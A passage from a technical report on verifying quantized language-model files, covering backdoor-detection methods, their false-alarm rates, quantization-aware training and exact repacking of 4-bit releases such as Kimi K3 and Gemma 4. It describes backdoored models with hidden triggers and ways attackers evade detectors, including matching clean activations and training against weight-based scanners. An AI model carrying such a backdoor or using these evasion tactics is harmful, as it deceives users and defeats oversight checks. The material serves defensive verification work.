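In both studies, the researchers already knew the trigger. When the trigger is absent from the prompt, a backdoored model can be almost indistinguishable from the original. Tanveer reports that on eight ordinary prompts, the Phi-2 backdoor described earlier never changed the most likely next token, and the average KL divergence in next-token probabilities was only 0.000015. A Q4_K_M version usually has a divergence of 0.01 to 0.03, roughly a thousand times as much. The models and texts differ, but ordinary quantization would clearly mask a change as small as the one in Phi-2.

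### How quantization sets the threshold

Quantization changes the logits and activations on every prompt, so a verifier can't treat every difference as suspicious. They first have to measure how much an honest quantized copy differs from the original on ordinary prompts. If the average difference is μ and its standard deviation across prompts is σ, a new prompt with difference D has the score

z = (D − μ) ÷ σ

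The threshold for z determines the number of false alarms. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 5% of harmless prompts score above a threshold of 1.645, which means about 500 false alarms in 10,000 prompts. The verifier has to raise the threshold to 3.72 to reduce the expected number to one.

Suppose the KL divergence of an untampered 4-bit copy from the original averages 0.020 per prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.010. If the verifier investigates prompts more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, the limit is 0.057. For an 8-bit copy whose mean and standard deviation are a tenth as large, the limit is 0.0057. If a partly matching trigger adds 0.03 to an average prompt, the total is 0.050 at 4 bits, which is below the limit, and 0.032 at 8 bits, which is well above it.

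Real differences often have a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, with a few harmless prompts far above the rest, so it is safer to set the threshold from the highest values measured on the honest copy. Finding the level that only one harmless prompt in 10,000 exceeds takes well over 10,000 prompts.

The verifier can reduce the background from rounding errors by comparing the published file with their own quantized copy instead of the full-precision original. If both use the same recipe and importance matrix, they have nearly the same rounding errors, which mostly cancel. If the errors were unrelated, the average squared difference would be roughly twice what it is when comparing with the original.

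### Looking for prompts close to the trigger

A side-by-side comparison is most useful when prompts that merely resemble the trigger also produce unusual activations. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for this effect without an exact original. They fine-tuned a clean, related model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learned the suspect's normal behavior, but not its response to a trigger that those prompts didn't contain. They then compared the two models on 518 groups of ten new prompts.

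One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they scored z = 6.1. A tester who knew nothing about the backdoor could have noticed this group of prompts and investigated further.

In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205, far above the threshold of 1.645. Prompts that nearly matched the trigger also exceeded the threshold in six of the eight models. The same threshold would flag about 26 of the 518 groups in a model with no backdoor, so someone has to review the results.

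The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Fine-tuning the clean model might also remove some of the background differences caused by quantization, but the experiments did not test this.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by keeping the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the backdoor responded to only 13% to 48% of triggers, down from 100%. They did not repeat the test on other backdoors.

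### Searching for the trigger itself

Other methods try to recover the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behavior in advance. Models often memorize the poisoned examples from their training, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce parts of these examples. It then tests those parts as possible triggers by looking for characteristic patterns in the model's attention and output.

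According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed sentence when triggered, flagged none of 13 clean models, and found working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code. However, it depends on memorized training data, and a backdoor added by editing the weights directly may not leave any. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization even in a backdoor they trained themselves.

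Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, the method then compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

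This method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in models with about 360 million weights. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the measurement it relies on low, and the method failed on all eight, while their backdoors still worked every time. Quantization error would also appear in the weight difference, and Khilar did not test quantized files.

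Tanveer's scanner instead inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and looks for suspicious output, such as commands. The table compares the four methods.

| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorized examples | 36 of 41 with a fixed output | 0 of 13 |
| Reading the weight difference | 14 of 14 small models | 0 of 6 |
| Trying rare tokens | 4 of 5 | None of 17 as "backdoored", but all 17 as "suspicious" |
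| Matching activations | 8 of 8, using prompts with the trigger | Not measured in the main tests |

The tests included too few clean models to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same calculation as for clean prompts, zero false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a true rate of up to 21%, and zero in six models is consistent with a rate of up to 39%. Even a 1% rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms among the roughly 226,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face.

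Results from one set of backdoors may not carry over to another. Khilar cites an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which the search methods recovered triggers about as well as guessing random sentences did. Results can also depend on model size. A related method for detecting backdoored adapters worked perfectly on models with 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

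The method from *Watch the Weights* checks prompts as users enter them. Khilar reports that it flagged 56% to 100% of prompts with a trigger and at most 1% of prompts without one. Such a monitor could stop an attack in progress, but a period without flagged prompts doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

### What black-box tests do well

Testing outputs can reveal broad changes with few prompts. If a fault affects one prompt in ten, 29 prompts are enough to find it with 95% confidence, and if it affects one in 100, 299 are enough. Using a 15-task test, Patodiya found files that were exact quantizations of their sources but were useless. The registries in that study document no such test, and Patodiya recommends that they run one on every low-bit version before publishing it.

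Output tests also cover the whole running system, so a wrong chat template, a tokenizer error or a bug in the inference program can change the answers even when every tensor is correct. The tester should use the same file, software and settings as in actual use, because some backdoors appear only at a particular precision, as on Liu and Yan's two servers.

Someone who uses a model through a hosting company can usually only test its outputs. These tests are more informative if the prompts come from the user's own work, with the same system prompt, languages and tools. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests show no problem, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar requests would cause one, as long as the company doesn't change the model. This limit covers only accidental encounters with a trigger, not attacks by someone who knows the trigger and can get it into a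 prompt.

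## Quantized releases made by the original developer

If a model's developer publishes the quantized file, users can compare their copy's hash with the official one instead of checking a repackager's work. Some developers convert and quantize their finished models with ordinary tools. Others train a model further so that it works well at low precision, and publish the result beside the ordinary version. Several of the largest open models now come only in 4-bit form.

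### Official conversions of finished models

IBM uses an automated workflow, kept in its *gguf* repository, to convert selected Granite models to GGUF, quantize them, test them and upload them to Hugging Face. The Granite language models come in BF16 and 14 quantized versions, from Q2_K to Q8_0.

The workflow uses a fixed llama.cpp release for each model family (b9850 for Granite 4.2), and the repository stores compiled copies of the quantizer, so a verifier could run IBM's program instead of guessing its build settings. The popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's census had no such record.

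IBM's basic test checks little more than whether a model starts and answers. One example has the model explain why the sky is blue and checks the answer for words such as "Rayleigh" or "scatter". After release, IBM also runs MMLU and two other benchmarks on its language models, but the results go to internal dashboards, so users can't see how much quality each file has lost. An official pipeline can also go wrong. After an update to the Transformers library, the exported configuration of IBM's vision models listed the wrong architecture, and the workflow now corrects it before conversion.

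Qwen's official GGUF files are harder to rebuild. Patodiya found the label "Instruct-AWQ" in the metadata of some of them, which suggests that Qwen rescaled the weights with AWQ before quantizing. If so, a verifier couldn't rebuild those files from the ordinary release without the scaling factors Qwen used for each channel. According to IBM, Ollama can't download the official GGUF version of Qwen2.5-14B because Qwen split it into several files. A repackager can merge them, but the merged file has no official hash.

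### How quantization-aware training works

Ordinary quantization rounds the weights after training has ended. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training, so the model can adapt to it:

1. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, called the master weight.
2. It rounds each master weight to the low-bit format and calculates the restored value.
3. In the forward pass, it runs the model with the restored values and measures the error in the output.
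4. In the backward pass, it calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each restored value changed slightly.
5. It uses that gradient to update the master weight, as if there had been no rounding.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 many times, then rounds the master weights once more to get the published codes.

Step 5 deliberately approximates the gradient of rounding. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes its code, so the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the model would learn nothing from it. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a model trained this way, calls the approximation the straight-through estimator. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same sequence for a much larger model, where the program rounds FP32 master weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the calculation.

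Suppose a master weight is 0.34 and the quantization step is 0.10, so the forward pass uses 0.30. A higher value would reduce the error, so each gradient update adds 0.004. After two updates the master weight is 0.348, which still rounds to 0.30. The third update raises it to 0.352, which rounds to 0.40, so the code changes from 3 to 4.

QAT helps most at very low precision. *QUASAR* (2026) compared quantization methods on five math benchmarks. The full-precision model averaged 46.1%. At 4 bits, GPTQ averaged 44.1% without further training, so QAT had only about two points to recover. At 2 bits, GPTQ fell to 0.6%, while standard QAT reached 18.7% and the paper's improved version reached 29.6%.

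### Why nobody else can rebuild a QAT release

In the example, anyone who quantizes the ordinary release gets the code 3, but the developer's QAT file has a 4. The nearest-code test would flag this weight just as it flags tampering. If training moves the weights by an average of a twentieth of a step, about 5% of the codes change, or about 1.5 billion in a model with 31 billion weights.

To reproduce those codes, a verifier would have to repeat the training. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) explains that QAT uses the same loss function as the original training and ideally the same data, which developers rarely publish. Even with the data, a verifier would need enormous computing power, and small differences between GPUs would probably still change some codes.

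Users of a QAT release therefore have to rely on the developer's hash or signature, and can't confirm how the developer made the file.

### Google's Gemma releases

Google offers QAT versions of its Gemma models in the older GGUF type Q4_0. On its *Gemma 3 QAT* collection page, Google says these versions offer quality similar to 16-bit weights with a third of the memory. The Gemma 4 versions followed in June 2026, as Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* (2026) reported.

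Google has released Q4_0 files for all five sizes of Gemma 4. It estimates that the largest needs 17.5 gigabytes of memory, down from 69.9 in BF16. The two smallest also come in a phone format that stores some parts of the model in 2 bits. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, reports higher overall quality than ordinary quantization but includes no scores to show how large the gain is.

Google also publishes the QAT weights as they were before the final rounding, in BF16, for people who need other formats. A verifier could quantize these weights and compare the result with Google's GGUF file. A match would confirm the final rounding, but not the training.

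Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT* reports that llama.cpp's usual Q4_0 conversion of these BF16 weights reproduced only 24.77% of the bytes exactly, because llama.cpp chooses different scales from those used in training. Unsloth's own method reproduced 99.96%. The table shows how far each version's next-token predictions were from those of the BF16 weights.

| Model | KL divergence, usual conversion | KL divergence, Unsloth | Same top token, usual conversion | Same top token, Unsloth |
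|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0.051 | 0.002 | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| E4B | 0.038 | 0.001 | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| 12B | 0.507 | 0.133 | 74.1% | 88.8% |
| 26B | 0.361 | 0.098 | 70.2% | 85.6% |
| 31B | 0.093 | 0.014 | 87.9% | 96.7% |

Unsloth publishes the files that do best here, and it does not say that the other column represents Google's own GGUF files. The results therefore show that a careless conversion can lose much of the benefit of QAT, but not that Google's files have this problem. Unsloth also does not explain why its 12B and 26B versions are so much further from the BF16 weights than the others.

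### Models released only at 4 bits

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 store most of their weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and every 32 weights share a scale that is a power of two. The format takes 4.25 bits per weight, according to *QATFactory* (2026). OpenAI quantized only the routed experts, the parts of the model that are used selectively for each token, because they contain most of the weights. *InfiX-V1* copies this choice and keeps everything else in BF16.

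Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 uses INT4, whose codes are evenly spaced integers, for its experts. Moonshot switched to MXFP4 for Kimi K3. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. In its model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot lists 2.8 trillion parameters and says it used quantization-aware training (QAT).

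On the discussion page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a user asked whether the company was keeping a 16-bit version for itself. Others replied that the 4-bit version is the model. QAT normally involves full-precision master weights, so Moonshot probably had some during training, but it released only the 4-bit model. Nobody outside the company can therefore measure how much the rounding reduced quality. K3 scored 93.5% on the science test GPQA Diamond, for example, but outsiders have no 16-bit version to compare it with.

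The table lists official low-bit versions of several well-known models.

| Model | Official low-bit format | Relation to the original release |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 4.2 | 14 GGUF versions | Converted from it |
| Qwen2.5 | GGUF | Converted from it |
| Google Gemma 4 | Q4_0 and a mobile format | Separate QAT version |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | MXFP4 experts | The original release itself |
| DeepSeek-V4 | MXFP4 experts | The original release itself |
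| Kimi K2.6 | INT4 experts | The original release itself |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 experts | The original release itself |

No one seems to have systematically counted official low-bit releases. They have become common among the largest open models, which are hard to run mainly because of the memory they need. But they are still a tiny share of all quantized files, as the count of Qwen conversions showed.

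### Repacking 4-bit weights exactly

Moonshot published K3 as safetensors files, so llama.cpp users still need someone to convert it to GGUF. The conversion can be exact because GGUF has an MXFP4 type with the same codes, block size and scales. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by Kuberwastaken, shows this for one expert matrix with 11,010,048 weights, which takes 5,849,088 bytes in both formats (5,505,024 for the codes and 344,064 for the scales).

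Only the order of the codes differs. Each byte holds two 4-bit codes, and the formats pair them differently within a block of 32 weights:

| Format | First byte | Second byte | Last byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's release | Weights 0 and 1 | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 30 and 31 |
| GGUF | Weights 0 and 16 | Weights 1 and 17 | Weights 15 and 31 |

The converter rearranges the codes and copies the scales without rounding anything. llama.cpp's decoder halves each scale and doubles the value of each code, but these changes cancel out. If e is the stored exponent and v is the code's value, then 2^(e−128) × 2v = 2^(e−127) × v.

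Kuberwastaken ran the conversion on all 2,760 tensors of the language model, found no mismatches and published a SHA-256 hash for each tensor. The conversion changes the values of only one small parameter, which llama.cpp stores as −exp(a), as it does for Mamba models. A second repackager, hudabey, published *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a converted model with a script that compares random samples of its expert weights with Moonshot's files.

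Users don't have to trust either repackager, because anyone with Moonshot's files can repeat the exact repacking and should get the same bytes for every expert tensor. Exact repacking needs no importance matrix or scale search, so the result shouldn't depend on the compiler or processor.

### When a detour through BF16 adds error

INT4 weights can also be converted to GGUF almost losslessly. In *Q4_0=INT4?* (ChuckMcSneed), a discussion about an earlier Kimi model, a repackager points out that the official weights and Q4_0 both use one scale for every 32 codes, stored as BF16 in the official weights and FP16 in Q4_0. A converter could copy the codes and convert only the scales, which is exact unless a scale is extremely large or small.

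Repackagers have expanded the weights to BF16 and quantized them again with llama.cpp. The result depends on how the quantizer chooses the scale. Suppose a block has an official scale of 0.10 and codes from −7 to 7, so its largest weight is 0.70. Another weight has code 3 and value 0.30.

| Rule for the new scale | New scale | Restored value of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight ÷ −8 (llama.cpp's default for Q4_0) | −0.0875 | 0.2625 |
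| Largest weight ÷ −7 (patched) | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The default rule normally reduces the error, but here it moves the grid away from the values the model was trained to use. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* credits the patched rule to the developer jukofyork and reports that it lowers the error from 1.8% to almost zero.

The patched rule finds the right scale only if the block contains a code of 7 or −7. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (2026), a study of QAT, uses a 4-bit grid that runs from −7 to 7, with a scale of one seventh of the largest value it can represent. If the quantizer used in training sets that value to the largest weight in each block, every block will contain one of those two codes. But in a block whose largest code is 6, the patched rule divides 0.60 by −7 and gets the wrong scale.

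Expanding INT4 weights to BF16 also causes a small rounding error. A BF16 scale has eight significant binary digits, and multiplying it by a code can produce a number that needs up to 11. Rounding that number to BF16 can shift it by up to 0.4%, which is too little to change the codes but can change the new scale. MXFP4 weights don't have this problem because their scales are powers of two, and multiplying by a power of two adds no digits.

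These remaining errors hardly affect quality. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 1.8419 for its most exact version of Kimi K2.6. In *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, ubergarm used the same patch, stored the other tensors in 8 bits and measured 1.8433. The difference is well within the margins of error, which are about 0.007 for each result. The errors do matter for a hash or bit-for-bit comparison, so a verifier should ask which route the repackager took.

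### Converting to a different low-bit format

A format with more bits can reproduce a 4-bit original less accurately. Q8_0 would store the block in the last example with a scale of 0.70 ÷ 127 = 0.0055, and 0.30 would become 0.2976. The file would be almost twice as large as the patched Q4_0 version but less exact. Such misalignment may explain why Unsloth found that higher precision made its Gemma QAT files worse, and why it offers only one general-purpose version of each model.

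Some formats can't hold all the original values. According to its model card, AMD's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* was made by expanding Moonshot's INT4 weights to BF16 and quantizing them to MXFP4. An MXFP4 code has only two significant binary digits, while the integers 5 and 7 need three. So every 5 and 7 has to change, even if the original scale is a power of two.

Another conversion of the model, *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, scored 89.05% on MMLU, compared with 89.62% for the official release. It also rounds the model's activations to 4 bits, so rounding the weights may not have caused the whole loss. The gap is 0.57 points on roughly 14,000 questions. With 14% churn, which Singh found typical for MMLU, that would be 1.8 standard errors and could be due to chance. With 5% churn, it would be three standard errors, and a real loss would be much more likely.

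NVIDIA converted K3 from MXFP4 to NVFP4, its own 4-bit format, and released the result as *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* on 14 August 2026. Both formats use the same code values, but NVFP4 has a scale for every 16 weights and another for the whole tensor. A converter could in principle keep every value by giving both halves of each MXFP4 block the block's original scale, as long as the scales in a tensor don't vary too widely. If the quantizer calculates new scales instead, some values will change, and decoding both versions and comparing them would reveal this.

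### The case for keeping independent repackagers

An official file doesn't help people whose computers can't run it. K3's exact GGUF version takes up 1.56 terabytes, and the much smaller versions come from repackagers. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* shows how much those versions differ.

| Version | Size in gigabytes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth, exact | 1,560 | 1.46 |
| Unsloth, 2-bit | 861 | 1.74 |
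| Unsloth, smaller 2-bit | 711 | 2.13 |
| Another repackager, 2-bit | 725 | 96 |
| Unsloth, 1-bit | 594 | 2.58 |
| Another repackager, 1-bit | 619 | 54.56 |

A vendor made these measurements of its competitors, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. Some repackagers compress models more than any developer is likely to. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its conversion keeps the attention layers and other dense parts exact and requantizes the official 4-bit experts, many of them to 2 bits.

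Repackagers also offer more choice for models of ordinary size. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared 53 files of the non-QAT model from four publishers. All four publishers' Q8_0 files gave identical results, but at lower precision the best file for a given size always came from Unsloth or bartowski, the two that offered the most versions.

Official versions can also arrive late or before any software can run them. Google released the QAT versions of Gemma 4 two months after the model. When Moonshot published K3, llama.cpp did not support its architecture, so the first exact GGUF files could not run in it. Unsloth had to build a modified copy of llama.cpp and rewrite the chat template in Jinja.

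Official releases also contain problems that can break a conversion. K3's tokenizer and generation settings specify different end tokens, and hudabey warns that a conversion using the tokenizer's version never stops generating text in a chat. Independent repackagers often find such problems first, as with the scale rule for Kimi, so fewer people would be looking for them if only developers converted models.

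Intermediaries can return even when a developer has tried to remove them. *gemma4 31b qat text only* reports that Ollama could not convert the layout of Google's QAT weights, and provides a text-only BF16 file for others to quantize. That file was made from another group's BF16 copy of Google's release. Anyone who quantizes it adds a third party to the chain, so a verifier would first have to compare the text-only file with Google's BF16 weights.

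An official hash also can't show that the developer is honest. A developer could use quantization-aware training to make a model misbehave at low precision. If the 4-bit version is the only release, users can't check for this by comparing it with a full-precision version. Exact repacking can't activate a backdoor that depends on new rounding, because it doesn't round the weights again. But the smaller versions that most people can run must be quantized again, which brings that risk back.
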